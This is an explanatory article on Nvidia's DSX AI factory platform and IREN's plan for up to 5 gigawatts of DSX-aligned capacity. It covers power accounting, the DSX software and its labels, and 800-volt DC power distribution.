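# Nvidia's DSX AI factory designs and IREN's plan for up to 5 gigawatts built to them

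## What is an AI factory, and what does a gigawatt of it mean?

"AI factory" is Nvidia's name for a data center built to train and run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors used for this work and publishes plans and software for AI factories under the brand DSX. On 7 May 2026, Nvidia and IREN, a company that builds data centers and rents out the computers in them, announced that they intend to support up to 5 gigawatts of DSX-aligned infrastructure at IREN's sites. A gigawatt is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly what one large nuclear reactor produces. Companies use gigawatts to measure several different things, so 5 gigawatts by one measure can be much less by another.

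Nvidia says ordinary data centers mostly store, process and serve information, while an AI factory turns data and energy into tokens. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and language models read and write text one token at a time. Nvidia also says builders often assemble ordinary data centers from components that weren't designed to work together, whereas an AI factory's chips, network, cooling and power supply form a single design. The word "factory" is marketing, and the distinction is less clear in practice. IREN, for example, runs AI processors in halls it built for bitcoin mining. Still, an important difference between the newest AI buildings and older data centers is how much electricity goes into each rack.

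### GPUs, racks and generations

The processor is a graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw video game images, which takes a huge number of small calculations done at the same time. Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic, so GPUs suit them too. A large AI model does not fit in one GPU's memory, so many GPUs have to share the work, and they spend part of their time waiting for data from each other.

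Nvidia packs GPUs close together. Its NVL72 is a rack, a cabinet somewhat taller than a person, in which very fast links connect 72 GPUs so that software can treat them as one machine. A slower network connects the racks to each other. Placing GPUs closer together improves performance because shorter links are faster, but it also concentrates heat, so these racks need liquid running past the chips, whereas older ones used fans.

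Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two. Most of IREN's current AI buildings use Blackwell, and the GB300, a late Blackwell model, recurs in IREN's figures. The next generation, Vera Rubin, pairs a new GPU (Rubin) with a new general-purpose processor (Vera). In March 2025 Nvidia scheduled a further generation, Feynman, for 2028. A building outlasts several generations of chips, so its designers have to guess the power and cooling needs of hardware that does not exist yet.

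### Why the industry counts in megawatts

Operators once described data centers mainly by floor area, which worked while most racks drew five or ten kilowatts (kW). Floor area is a poor measure of a building such as Horizon 1, IREN's first large liquid-cooled AI data center, at Childress in Texas. Its design allows for up to 200 kW in a single rack, according to Data Center Map's directory entry *IREN Horizon 1*. Such a hall could use twenty times the electricity of an older one of the same size.

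Power is also a fair guide to how much computing a site can hold. IREN (2025) estimated that 50 MW of power for computing equipment at Horizon 1 would support more than 19,000 GB300 GPUs. That comes to about 2.6 kW for each GPU, or 190 kW for every 72. The GPU uses about half of this, and the rest powers the other processors, memory, storage and network.

Power is also scarce. A company can usually order GPUs and put up a building faster than it can get a new connection to the high-voltage grid. On IREN's results call of 7 May 2026, co-chief executive Daniel Roberts put power first in a list of things that "take years to permit, finance and build", according to the transcript in IREN's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 8 May. Accordingly, IREN's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 27 August gives the value of the company's recent contracts in dollars per megawatt, and Nvidia measures the efficiency of an AI factory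 in tokens per watt.

### Gross power, IT load and PUE

A site's megawatts can refer to its gross power or its IT load. Gross power is the electrical capacity of the whole site, while IT load is the part available to computing equipment, meaning servers with their GPUs, storage and network switches. According to Data Center Map, Horizon 1 has three data halls, a liquid-cooling plant, equipment to release the heat outdoors, duplicate electrical distribution and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which bridges short interruptions. IT load is smaller than gross power because pumps and fans draw power, transformers and UPS units lose some as heat, and designers hold some capacity in reserve.

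The same buildings can therefore have two correct power figures. Data Center Dynamics' *IREN plans 75MW liquid-cooled AI data center in Texas* gave Horizon 1 as 75 MW, while IREN (2026) describes it as the first of four deployments of 50 MW of IT load each. Baxtel, an industry directory, lists both figures. In May, Roberts put the four Horizon buildings at 300 MW in total, while SiliconANGLE's *AI data center firm IREN's stock soars after it strikes $2.1B deal* (2026) put the Microsoft contract they serve at 200 MW.

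The same comparison works for IREN's targets for its whole AI business, because the company published them in gross terms on 13 August 2026 and as IT load two weeks later.

| AI capacity | Gross power | IT load | Gross ÷ IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon 1 | 75 MW | 50 MW | 1.5 |
| Horizons 1 to 4 | 300 MW | 200 MW | 1.5 |
| IREN's target for the end of 2026 | 480 MW | about 300 MW | 1.6 |
| IREN's target for the end of 2027 | about 1,200 MW | about 800 MW | 1.5 |

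The 1.6 may just be rounding. On the May call, IREN described its 2027 additions at Childress as 100 MW of IT load in two more Horizon buildings plus 250 MW of converted air-cooled halls, and gave the total as 400 MW gross. That total is right only if the 100 MW of IT load counts as 150 MW gross, which is again a ratio of 1.5.

The 5 gigawatts is probably a gross figure, since it matches the total grid power that IREN says it has obtained. Dividing by 1.5, the ratio at Childress, leaves about 3.3 gigawatts for computers. At the density IREN estimated for Horizon 1, that would be enough for about 1.27 million GB300 GPUs, or fewer of a later model that draws more power per chip. The ratio may differ at sites with a different climate or different backup arrangements.

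It is tempting to call that 1.5 the site's power usage effectiveness, or PUE, the industry's standard measure of overhead. PUE is a ratio too, but of energy actually used:

PUE = energy that enters the site ÷ energy that reaches the computing equipment

Operators normally measure PUE over a full year, and a PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. The planning ratio instead compares two capacities, which a designer has to size for the hottest afternoon of the year, with every computer busy and some equipment out of service. Most hours are less demanding. As an invented example, suppose the computers in a 75 MW building with 50 MW of IT load draw an average of 45 MW over a year, and everything else draws 9 MW. The PUE is then 54 ÷ 45, or 1.2, while the planning ratio is still 75 ÷ 50, or 1.5.

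Confusing the two ratios leads to errors. Dividing 5 gigawatts by a PUE of 1.2 gives almost 4.2 gigawatts of computing, far more than IREN's plans imply. If 1.5 were read as a PUE, Horizon 1 would seem to waste a third of its electricity, which the ratio doesn't show. The gap between the two ratios is real capacity that sits idle for much of the year, and operators would like to use it. IREN plans to add liquid-cooled computers at three of its Canadian sites in 2027 to use what it calls "power headroom", and part of Nvidia's DSX software serves a similar purpose.

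### IREN and the miners' grid connections

IREN began in 2018 as an Australian bitcoin mining startup called Iris Energy, according to SiliconANGLE, and took its current name in 2024, when it turned toward renting out GPUs. Bitcoin miners run machines that guess at a numerical puzzle trillions of times a second, and they collect new bitcoin when a guess succeeds. Everyone's bitcoin sells at the same price, so the miner with the cheapest electricity has the advantage. Miners therefore went to remote places with plenty of power and few other buyers. They didn't need a city nearby, and they needed little backup because an outage costs a miner only the income from the hours lost.

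Several bitcoin mining companies already owned large grid connections when AI companies began looking for them. According to Baxtel, IREN bought its first Texas land in 2022, with 420 acres at Childress directly connected to a 345-kilovolt transmission line and 500 acres at Sweetwater with an agreement for 600 MW. A miner that switches to AI can use the same grid connection and keep the land, the substation and sometimes the hall, so it skips much of the wait that a newcomer would face.

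Mining chips can only mine, and IREN wrote off $639 million in the year to June 2026, mostly because it was taking mining hardware out of service. The mining halls also need work. In British Columbia, IREN had to plan backup generators and uninterruptible power supplies for all its GPUs, because customers who rent computers expect them to stay on. Converted halls with air cooling are quicker to bring into use than new liquid-cooled ones, but racks like the NVL72 need liquid cooling, so IREN builds new halls for them.

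IREN has moved quickly from mining bitcoin to renting out AI computers. In the year to June 2025, bitcoin brought in $485 million of its $501 million in revenue. In the quarter to September 2026, AI computer rental brought in $200 million and mining $28 million, according to Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln*.

### From land to working capacity

Announcements about data centers tend to run together half a dozen stages that can lie years apart. IREN's sites offer an example of each.

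Land comes first, but means little on its own. The next stage is what IREN calls secured power, which is grid capacity it says it has obtained, whether or not it has built anything to use it. IREN reported 2,910 MW of contracted grid power in August 2025 and 5 gigawatts of secured power in May 2026. On the May call, Roberts said the 5 gigawatts was "not a pipeline number or an aspiration". In its written results that day, IREN (2026) was less careful, using "5GW secured power" in one place and "5GW global data center pipeline" in another. IREN also lists the risk that power at secured sites will be "materially less than initially expected" or arrive too late. Companies list many risks that never happen, so this isn't a forecast, but secured power is evidently less certain than connected power.

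A site is energized once its substation is live. This is a solid milestone, but the site may not have any computers yet. IREN energized the substation at Sweetwater 1, a site planned for 1,400 MW, in spring 2026. At that time, construction was just starting on the site's first data halls, which are designed for 200 MW of IT load.

The finished building comes next, and then the GPUs. In May 2026 IREN had 80 MW of data center capacity ready at Mackenzie, in British Columbia, and expected to begin installing GPUs there in the second half of the year. "Operating" capacity can also mislead when the operator mines bitcoin. In August 2025 IREN had 810 MW of operating data centers and 1,900 GPUs, which would have needed about 5 MW even if each drew as much power as a GB300. Nearly all the rest was for bitcoin mining.

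Installed GPUs do not earn revenue immediately. Technicians have to connect them, test them under load and replace the ones that fail, a process called commissioning, and the customer then runs its own checks before accepting them. IREN tells investors that revenue will build up over the months after it delivers each data center, and only as commissioning, testing and customer acceptance proceed. This stage can be long. Baxtel dates the energizing of Horizon 1 to the last quarter of 2025, and IREN announced Microsoft's acceptance on 13 August 2026, at least seven months later.

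## What does Nvidia's DSX consist of?

DSX is a collection of building plans, software and simulation tools. Nvidia launched it in October 2025 and has since added parts and renamed others. When IREN and Nvidia announced their plan for up to 5 gigawatts on 7 May 2026, DSX had one reference design and four sets of software. Nvidia added much of the rest on 31 May.

### From blueprint to platform

DSX grew out of Omniverse, Nvidia's software for building detailed 3D models of physical things. Nvidia already had an Omniverse blueprint for modeling AI factories when it announced Omniverse DSX, according to ManufacturingTomorrow's *NVIDIA and Partners Build America's AI Infrastructure* (2025). Nvidia's launch post for the new version, Mills's *NVIDIA Launches Omniverse DSX Blueprint*, described a process in which engineers design the building as a software model, manufacturers deliver factory-made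 sections of the building, and operators then use the same model to monitor the finished site. The launch version had three parts, called Flex, Boost and Exchange. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces reference design for gargantuan gigawatt-scale Omniverse DSX data centers* described the intended customers as newcomers with little experience of such buildings.

On 16 March 2026 Nvidia (2026) released the Vera Rubin DSX AI Factory reference design, a guide to the building and its computers for one generation of chips. It came with the software Max-Q, Flex, Exchange and Sim. On 31 May Nvidia (2026) began to call DSX a platform and added MaxLPS and DSX OS. The DSX POD, a factory-built container of computing equipment, followed in October (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia's Berlin GTC*). Nvidia's product page now lists six technologies.

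| Part | Purpose | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| DSX Reference Design | Plans for the computers and the building | March 2026 |
| DSX Sim | Modeling a site before and after construction | March 2026, around the October 2025 blueprint |
| DSX Flex | Changing power use in response to grid signals | October 2025 |
| DSX Exchange | Passing messages between building equipment and computers | October 2025 |
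| DSX MaxLPS | Running more GPUs within a fixed power supply | May 2026, after Boost and Max-Q |
| DSX OS | Setting up servers, placing jobs on them and handling faults | May 2026 |

Boost and Max-Q are almost certainly two names for the same product. In October 2025, Mills defined Boost as running computing jobs at "Max-Q efficiency", the point of best performance per watt, to get up to 30% more GPU throughput from the same power. Nvidia makes the same 30% claim for DSX Max-Q in its catalog entry for the blueprint, and Max-Q replaces Boost in the March list.

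MaxLPS looks like a successor that absorbed Max-Q. Nvidia presented MaxLPS as new in May and left Max-Q off the list of existing parts. MaxLPS has the same aim as Max-Q but also covers 45 °C liquid cooling and site layout. Nvidia's headline claim also changed, from 30% more throughput to "up to 40% more GPUs". The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a GPU that runs on less power usually does somewhat less work. 40% more GPUs should therefore give less than 40% more output.

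### What the reference design specifies

The reference design covers computing, networking, storage and the arrangement of hardware into clusters, as well as power, cooling, controls and the building's civil, structural and architectural design. Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* describes an example site in the 250 MW class. The 157-acre site has a 972,500-square-foot building and four computing halls. Its 1,536 GPU racks hold 110,592 GPUs. The computers and their cooling account for 240 MW, and a central block of network and storage equipment takes another 22.8 MW. Five gigawatts would power at most 19 such sites, and fewer once designers set aside reserve capacity.

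Builders repeat a block called a Scalable Unit. Each has an aisle of GPU racks, enclosed to keep hot exhaust air away from the cool supply, and a second aisle of supporting equipment. The example has 96 units, which works out to 16 racks and 1,152 GPUs per unit. A standard hall contains 18 units and a MaxLPS hall contains 24. The example has 24 per hall, so it must be the MaxLPS version. Its power budget is also consistent with that version. The budget of 240 MW for 1,536 racks is about 156 kW per rack, including cooling, while Nvidia rates a GPU cabinet at 198 to 330 kW depending on the configuration. The racks therefore can't all run at full power at once, and the design seems to depend on software to keep them within the limit.

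The network helps determine the building's shape. Fiber links between GPUs can't exceed 500 meters in this design, so the main switches sit in the middle with the halls on either side. If a single-story building would make the links too long, Nvidia suggests an H-shaped one. The network comes in fixed sizes of 10, 16, 21, 32, 42, 64 and 128 units. A project that falls between two sizes uses the larger, so the 96-unit example would need the 128-unit network. The central block also houses storage for training data and for checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model.

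The facility plans run from the substation to the cooling plant and include the building management system, which controls pumps, valves and alarms. The civil works include two basins that collect rainwater from the roofs and paving and release it at about the rate it drained from the land before construction.

Builders can change or omit much of the design. Nvidia says partners may adopt whichever elements suit them, one at a time, and that DSX "does not require a fully NVIDIA-supplied facility". Large batteries are optional. Nvidia's list of approved equipment is a starting point for choosing parts, and layouts and capacities vary by project. But the design is specific to a chip generation, so a company building in several phases may need a different version for each.

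Outsiders can read the overview but not the full design. Nvidia requires a partner login for the three detailed documents: the Vera Rubin NVL72 design, the matching facilities design and a general design guide, whose version 2.0 dates from 19 August 2026. Nvidia also restricted its MaxLPS and Flex documents in June 2026, but in November its documentation site no longer marked them as restricted. The simulation blueprint, the Exchange message formats and the test guidelines for batteries are public. Outsiders can therefore check whether equipment sends messages in the right format, but they can't compare a whole building with the detailed plans.

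### DSX OS

DSX OS is a set of programs for running a large cluster of GPUs. It works on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux. Nvidia developed infrastructure software for its own cloud service, DGX Cloud, and is now releasing it as open source so that other operators don't have to write their own. Operators can start with one program and add others later.

The programs handle different stages of a server's use. When a new server arrives, NVIDIA Infra Controller, or NICo, sets it up and separates one customer's machines from another's. AI Cluster Runtime then supplies a tested combination of software versions, because small differences between thousands of servers can cause failures that are hard to trace. Many operators assign jobs to machines with Kubernetes, a common open source system. Nvidia's KAI Scheduler and Run:ai add rules for GPUs that let operators put the pieces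 of one large job on GPUs with fast links between them, or divide one GPU among several small jobs. Once a model is ready for users, Dynamo spreads the work of answering them across many GPUs.

Hardware fails every day in a cluster of this size. A program called NVSentinel monitors the GPUs and takes faulty machines out of service, so staff don't have to respond to each alarm.

Most of DSX OS is open source, but not everything under the DSX brand is. Nvidia open-sourced the full Run:ai platform only in October 2026, according to its *DSX* page for developers. Fleet Intelligence, which tracks GPU health across sites, is a managed service run by Nvidia, and its public code on GitHub covers only the agent that operators install. Nvidia still offers Dynamic Power Software, the control program inside MaxLPS, as a developer preview and tells operators not to use it in production outside an authorized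 collaboration.

### DSX Exchange and the path of a coolant leak

The people who run a data center's cooling plant and the people who run its computers traditionally use separate systems. DSX Exchange connects these systems through an event bus, a shared message service. A device publishes a message under a topic, such as the temperature of a certain rack, and every program that subscribes to the topic receives it. This lets two systems share data without a custom connection.

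Nvidia's *Architecture* page for Exchange describes three components: a bus that runs on NATS, an open source messaging program; a published schema that fixes topic names and message contents; and a login service that controls who can read or write each topic. Nvidia chose an older version of MQTT, a common messaging standard for industrial devices, because most building equipment already uses it. Contractors can connect with any standard MQTT software and don't need special Nvidia code, according to Nvidia's *Integrator Quickstart*.

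A site runs one central cluster of servers for shared services and one or more clusters that control groups of computers. Messages stay within their own cluster unless the operator chooses to pass them on. If the same topic appears in two of the routing lists, the messaging program crashes, and the installer gives no warning.

A coolant leak shows how the parts fit together.

1. A sensor in a rack detects liquid, and the building management system registers a leak.
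2. The building management system publishes the leak to Exchange. Contractors prepare for this in advance with the help of Nvidia's *BMS Integration Companion Guide*. They give each rack a permanent identifier and each value a fixed meaning. In the format for leaks in a rack's trays, from Nvidia's *Rack Metadata* page, 0 means "NoLeak" and 1 means "Leak".
3. NICo receives the message and turns it into a health report on that rack. According to Nvidia's *Health Probe IDs*, a faulty sensor also triggers a report, but without the leak label, because a broken sensor doesn't prove that anything is leaking.
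4. The report blocks the rack's servers from new customers. Under the rules in Nvidia's *Health alert classifications*, a request for one of these servers fails unless it uses a special feature for targeting a particular machine.
5. Jobs already on the rack have to move. Nvidia's design gives this task to NICo as well: it cordons the servers, so that they receive no new jobs, and moves the existing ones elsewhere. Nvidia's *Automate Kubernetes AI Cluster Health with NVSentinel* describes similar steps for faults in the GPUs themselves. NVSentinel also marks the machine as unhealthy so that the job scheduler can take account of it.

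Messages can also travel in the other direction. A program on the computing side can publish a request to shut off the liquid to a rack, but only if the building management system has named that program as a permitted sender, according to Nvidia's *Rack Integration* page. The building management system still operates the valves, which is sensible because a software error in the computing cluster then can't close one directly.

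Nvidia says the leak path lets operators move work "in seconds, not minutes", but the architecture page includes no measurements. Operators with GB200 or GB300 racks can also automate leak handling without DSX Exchange by using Mission Control, a separate product that Nvidia licenses and that has its own connection to the building management system.

### Manassas and the sites Nvidia names

Nvidia says it validated the October 2025 blueprint at its AI Factory Research Center in Manassas, Virginia, on a site owned by the data center company Digital Realty. According to Mills, Nvidia recorded the center's construction as a recipe that other builders can repeat. This is evidence that Nvidia and its partners used the method once, on a real building. Mills gives no size or test results for the center, which was then too new to show how a site performs over several years. The announcement also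 came before the Vera Rubin design, MaxLPS and DSX OS. Nvidia still offers the architecture for sites from 100 MW to several gigawatts.

The clearest example of a large site in Nvidia's announcements is a multi-gigawatt one in West Virginia. Nvidia said in March 2026 that the cloud company Nscale and the equipment maker Caterpillar were bringing the Vera Rubin designs "to life" there, but it gave no completion date. Nvidia also said that the data center operator Switch was building its AI factories with the Omniverse blueprint and keeping its software models of them consistent with the Rubin DSX specifications.

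In May Nvidia named eight cloud companies deploying "core components" of DSX: CoreWeave, Crusoe, Firmus, IREN, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale and Yotta. It listed those components as Sim, MaxLPS and DSX OS. Nvidia's technical post on DSX OS lists IREN among the companies integrating the software that sets up and manages servers. The post's examples of MaxLPS users are CoreWeave, Firmus, Lambda, Nscale and Phaidra, which makes control software. The list may be incomplete, so IREN's absence is only weak evidence that it doesn't use MaxLPS. Neither announcement gives the number of megawatts running on any part of DSX.

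### "DSX-ready", "Exemplar Cloud" and "DSX-aligned"

Nvidia and its partners use several labels that sound like certificates. They apply to different things, and only some have published tests.

| Label | Applies to | Published criteria | Who runs the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSX Ready | Products and software | Some, by product category | Suppliers, for at least batteries and cooling units |
| Exemplar Cloud | Performance of working GPU clusters | At least 95% of Nvidia's reference result | Cloud providers, using Nvidia's benchmarks |
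| DSX-aligned | Sites and designs | None | No published process |

In May 2026 Nvidia described machines from Dell, Lenovo, Foxconn and other manufacturers as "DSX-ready systems" without giving a standard for the term. It has since made DSX Ready a formal designation for products that meet the requirements for their category. Some of the testing is public. Nvidia publishes a procedure that battery suppliers carry out themselves, and its *DSX Directory* holds qualification documents for the units that pump coolant to the racks. Nvidia also lists approved equipment in an online marketplace. Nautilus Data Technologies (2026), for example, announced in August that Nvidia had validated and listed its 3.2 MW cooling unit. Builders can use these listings to find suitable components, but a site built entirely from them can still have a poor layout or too little backup.

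Exemplar Cloud has the clearest threshold. Oracle's *OCI Achieves NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud Validation* explains that a provider runs a public set of benchmark jobs and must come within 5% of Nvidia's target results. Nvidia reports that partners' clusters routinely fall 8% to 12% short on identical hardware because of software and system settings. The tests can be small compared with a whole site. *Nscale Achieves NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud Status on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (Chowdhury, 2026) says Nscale ran each job on 512 GPUs, less than half a percent of the number in Nvidia's 250 MW example. Exemplar Cloud is useful to customers who rent GPUs, but a cluster can pass in a building that doesn't follow the DSX facilities design.

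Nvidia (2026) publishes more detailed requirements for cloud companies that supply it with GPU capacity. They cover the whole service and, since September, its operation. Their *Appendix* links to a set of tests that anyone can run.

Nvidia also has an older label for buildings, DGX-Ready, which dates from 2019. Uptime Institute's *What makes a data center DGX-Ready?* (2025) counted 38 certified data center companies. The institute, which advises on data center reliability, found that the program checks whether a building can support Nvidia's own servers. The program doesn't assess the building's wider design or resilience, and little information about the program is public.

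The IREN announcement uses the phrase "DSX-aligned", which has no published criteria, and Nvidia names nobody who checks it. Nvidia's product page uses the phrase in passing for infrastructure designed and operated with the help of the DSX documents. Other companies apply it to their own work. In *Siemens and Partners Develop Reference Architecture Purpose-Built for NVIDIA AI Data Centers* (2026), Siemens uses "DSX Vera Rubin-aligned" for an electrical and control design that it developed with Nvidia and the battery company Fluence. Since Nvidia lets partners pick the parts they want, the phrase could describe either a new campus that follows the facilities design closely or a converted mining hall that runs a few DSX programs. A contract could set a stricter standard, but the phrase alone doesn't commit IREN to any particular building, cooling system or software.

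## How does a DSX site carry power from the grid to the chips?

Electricity arrives at a large AI site at more than 100,000 volts, but a GPU runs on less than one volt, so transformers and electronic converters lower the voltage in steps. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so delivering the same power at a higher voltage takes less current, and the wires can be thinner and lose less energy as heat. Grids supply alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second, while chips need direct current (DC), which flows one way. In the standard DSX design, power supplies inside the rack convert AC to DC. For more powerful racks, Nvidia wants to make this conversion earlier and distribute direct current at 800 volts (800 VDC).

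### From the transmission line to the chip

Nvidia's facilities design begins with a substation on the site, where transformers lower the voltage to 34.5 kilovolts (kV). Switchgear, a bank of switches and breakers, then sends the power around the campus on two separate circuits. One feeds the GPUs, and the other feeds the central block of network and storage equipment, which has to be more reliable. Near the halls, more transformers lower the voltage to 480 volts. Power supplies in each rack convert this to 54-volt direct current, which a copper bar carries to the trays of processors. Converters on the circuit boards then lower the voltage to the level the chips use.

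| Stage | Voltage | DSX design | Left to the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Over 100 kV AC | Substation with transformers to 34.5 kV | Terms with the utility, any power plant on site |
| Campus distribution | 34.5 kV AC | Separate circuits for GPUs and central equipment | Layout, type of switchgear |
| Backup | 34.5 kV AC | Generators for the central equipment | Whether to add large batteries, and how many |
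| Hall distribution | 480 V AC | Four feeds per rack, of which three are enough | Equipment suppliers |
| Rack | 54 V DC | Nvidia's rack and power supplies | AC or 800 VDC input |
| Circuit board | 54 V to under 1 V DC | Nvidia's electronics | Almost nothing |

Only the last two rows are fixed for a company that buys Nvidia's racks, and it can change the rest of the plan. ASUS, which sells Vera Rubin systems, lists backup power, generators and power delivery to the rack among the things its customers still have to assess.

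*Siemens and Partners Develop Reference Architecture Purpose-Built for NVIDIA AI Data Centers* describes a variant of the DSX design that takes power from the utility at 34.5 kV, one stage later than Nvidia's design does. The site needs 136 MW in total for 100 MW of IT load, a ratio of 1.36, while IREN plans with about 1.5. At the Siemens ratio, 5 gigawatts would leave about 3.7 gigawatts for computers instead of 3.3.

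### Backup and spare equipment

Engineers use N for the amount of equipment a site needs to carry its full load. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* gives the example of a site that needs ten transformers. With N, the site buys ten, and any failure reduces capacity. With N+1, it buys eleven, so it can lose one, or switch one off for maintenance, and still run at full load. N+2 means twelve transformers, and 2N means twenty.

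DSX uses different levels of redundancy for different equipment. The backup generators are N+2, and Nvidia's target for the central network equipment and its cooling is 99.999% availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year. The units that pump coolant to the racks are N+1. Each GPU rack has four power feeds and can run on any three, which engineers call "4-to-make-3". This requires a third more capacity than the rack uses, whereas 2N would require double.

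Nvidia's public overview is less clear about backup for the GPUs, which the 99.999% target doesn't cover. Their cooling plant has no UPS and restarts on backup generators after a grid failure, but the overview doesn't mention a UPS or generators for the GPU racks. Leaving the racks without backup could be reasonable for training, since a job can restart from its last checkpoint. It is less suitable for a company that rents out GPUs, such as IREN, which planned both kinds of backup in British Columbia. Siemens chose a standard called Tier III, according to Indian Chemical News' *Siemens unveils reference architecture for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI factories*. Operators of a Tier III site can take any single component out of service for maintenance without stopping the computers.

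### How much power a rack needs

A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack draws about 225 kW, compared with about 150 kW for a GB300 rack, according to the market research firm TrendForce in *NVIDIA's 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026). *Inside the 800VDC Revolution* (Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Vera Rubin racks at 180 to 220 kW. Nvidia's white paper *800 VDC Architecture* (Huntington and Tu, 2026) lists 330 kW, but as the most that the rack's power equipment supports, which probably explains most of the gap. All of these figures are close to or above the 200 kW per rack that IREN's Horizon 1 allows.

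Rack power and timing are much less certain for the next generation, Rubin Ultra. TrendForce and Bontigui and colleagues both expect Nvidia's new rack for it, Kyber, to need about 660 kW. But Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, noted that the version Nvidia showed in 2026 seemed to have half the GPU density of the 600 kW rack it showed in 2025, and thought it might need only 300 kW. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that manufacturing problems had delayed Kyber from 2027 to 2028, and that Nvidia had switched to a smaller Rubin Ultra chip. Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact," and gave no details, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026).

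| Rack | Power | Needs 800 VDC? |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | About 150 kW | No |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | About 180–225 kW, equipment for up to 330 kW | No, but it is an option |
| Rubin Ultra in a Kyber rack | About 660 kW expected | Yes |

Rubin Ultra chips may not need 800 VDC if Nvidia first sells them in its current type of rack. Huntington and Tu describe a liquid-cooled version of the 54-volt equipment that can supply up to 570 kW.

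### The arithmetic of 800 volts

Nvidia expects racks to reach about a megawatt. At that power, the current inside the rack becomes very large at 54 volts:

1,000,000 watts ÷ 54 volts ≈ 18,500 amperes

1,000,000 watts ÷ 800 volts = 1,250 amperes

The energy a conductor loses as heat rises with the square of the current. At 800 volts the current is about 15 times smaller, so the loss in the same conductor is about 220 times smaller. Designers use much of this advantage to make the conductors thinner. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a 1 MW rack at around 50 volts would need about 200 kg of copper bars. Space becomes a problem even sooner. They calculate that at Kyber's expected power, 54-volt power supplies would fill about a whole rack and leave no room for computers.

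For whole systems, Nvidia claims an efficiency gain of only up to 5%. One reason is that the 220-fold reduction applies inside the rack. The cables in the hall already carry 480 volts as three-phase AC, which uses three wires. The current in each wire is the power divided by 1.73 times the voltage, so delivering a megawatt takes about 1,200 amperes in each of the three wires. At 800 VDC, it takes 1,250 amperes in each of two. If the wires are the same size, the total loss falls by about 28%, mostly because there is one fewer wire.

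The wiring in today's typical AC system also wastes little energy. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that 82% of the power entering the system reaches the chips. The converters on the circuit boards lose 8% of what passes through them, the power supplies in the rack lose 6%, and the UPS loses about 3%. Everything else, including the transformers and all the wiring, loses only about 2%. Every version of 800 VDC that the researchers model still has the circuit-board converters, which lose the most.

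Their estimate rises to 83.7% when an operator adds 800 VDC equipment to an existing hall, 86.5% if the operator also removes the central UPS, and 87.4% in the most advanced design, which they expect after 2029. Removing the UPS brings about half of the total gain and doesn't require 800 VDC. Google and Meta did it years ago in halls that use AC, with batteries in the racks instead. A DSX site that already has no central UPS for its GPUs would therefore gain less than 5% from switching to 800 VDC. Bontigui and colleagues put the full saving, including the UPS removal, at 69 MW for each gigawatt of IT load, or almost 230 MW for the 3.3 gigawatts that IREN might have. These figures are modeled, and nobody has yet measured them at a working site of this size.

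### Power racks, power centers and power blocks

Builders can keep AC or use any of the three ways Nvidia offers to install 800 VDC. Huntington and Tu say AC is the default for DSX today and that Nvidia will add the alternatives to the reference design.

The power rack is a cabinet that stands beside the computers in an ordinary AC hall and converts 480 volts AC to 800 volts DC. It can supply about 660 kW, and Nvidia scheduled production for the third quarter of 2026. Efficiency hardly improves because a Vera Rubin rack still uses 54 volts internally and has to convert the power again. An operator might still buy a power rack now because it frees space in the computer rack, can hold batteries that supply 80 kW for a minute, and prepares the hall for later racks. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that it costs $400,000 to $500,000, about ten times the price of the standard equipment.

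A power center does the same job for a row of racks and supplies up to 2 MW. Huntington and Tu expect the first ones in the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest. DC power blocks of about 4.8 MW would supply 800 VDC to a whole hall and can stand outdoors in containers. Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* recommends them for new facilities. A later type, which Nvidia expects around 2029, would convert 34.5 kV directly to 800 VDC with a solid-state transformer. This device uses fast electronic switches and a small transformer instead of a large iron one.

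A builder starting now therefore has to choose between an AC hall that suits Vera Rubin and one it can adapt to Kyber. With power racks, it can postpone part of that decision. TrendForce doesn't expect wide use of 800 VDC until 2028.

### Arcs, electrical codes and shortages

Direct current at 800 volts is harder to switch off safely than alternating current. When a connector comes loose or a switch opens under load, the current can jump the gap as an arc, a discharge hot enough to burn people and destroy equipment. Alternating current on an American grid falls to zero 120 times a second, and the arc can go out each time, whereas an arc can continue with direct current because it never falls to zero.

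Nvidia's design therefore includes a connector that cuts the power before it unlocks, and sensors for heat and leaking current. Electronic circuit breakers can stop a fault in less than a millisecond, while the mechanical breakers Nvidia is considering can take up to 20 milliseconds. But Huntington and Tu expect the first systems to rely mainly on mechanical breakers, because electronic ones still have to become cheaper, easier to buy and certified for this use. They list four possible ways to ground the system but haven't chosen one. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* reports that high-resistance grounding, which limits the current in a fault, is mandatory, but the white paper lists it only as a candidate.

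Electrical codes also do not yet fully cover 800 VDC. Supporters hope the 2029 edition of the National Electrical Code, which nearly every American state adopts, will do so. Bontigui and colleagues expect that edition to cover it only partly, with complete rules coming in 2032 or 2035. Until then, a builder that distributes 800 VDC through a hall needs approval from local inspectors for each site, which is easier for Google than for a small company. A technician can replace a server tray at 48 volts with little protection, but many jobs near an 800-volt rack would probably require a qualified electrical worker in protective clothing. The power rack avoids some of these problems because it keeps the 800 volts within a short row. Huntington and Tu say manufacturers can certify the power rack under existing standards for computer equipment.

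Nvidia says more than 80 companies are building 800 VDC equipment, but solid-state transformers are far from ready. No supplier had completed safety certification of one for data centers by May 2026, according to Bontigui and colleagues. Most models on sale also accept only about 15 kV, while DSX campuses distribute power at 34.5 kV.

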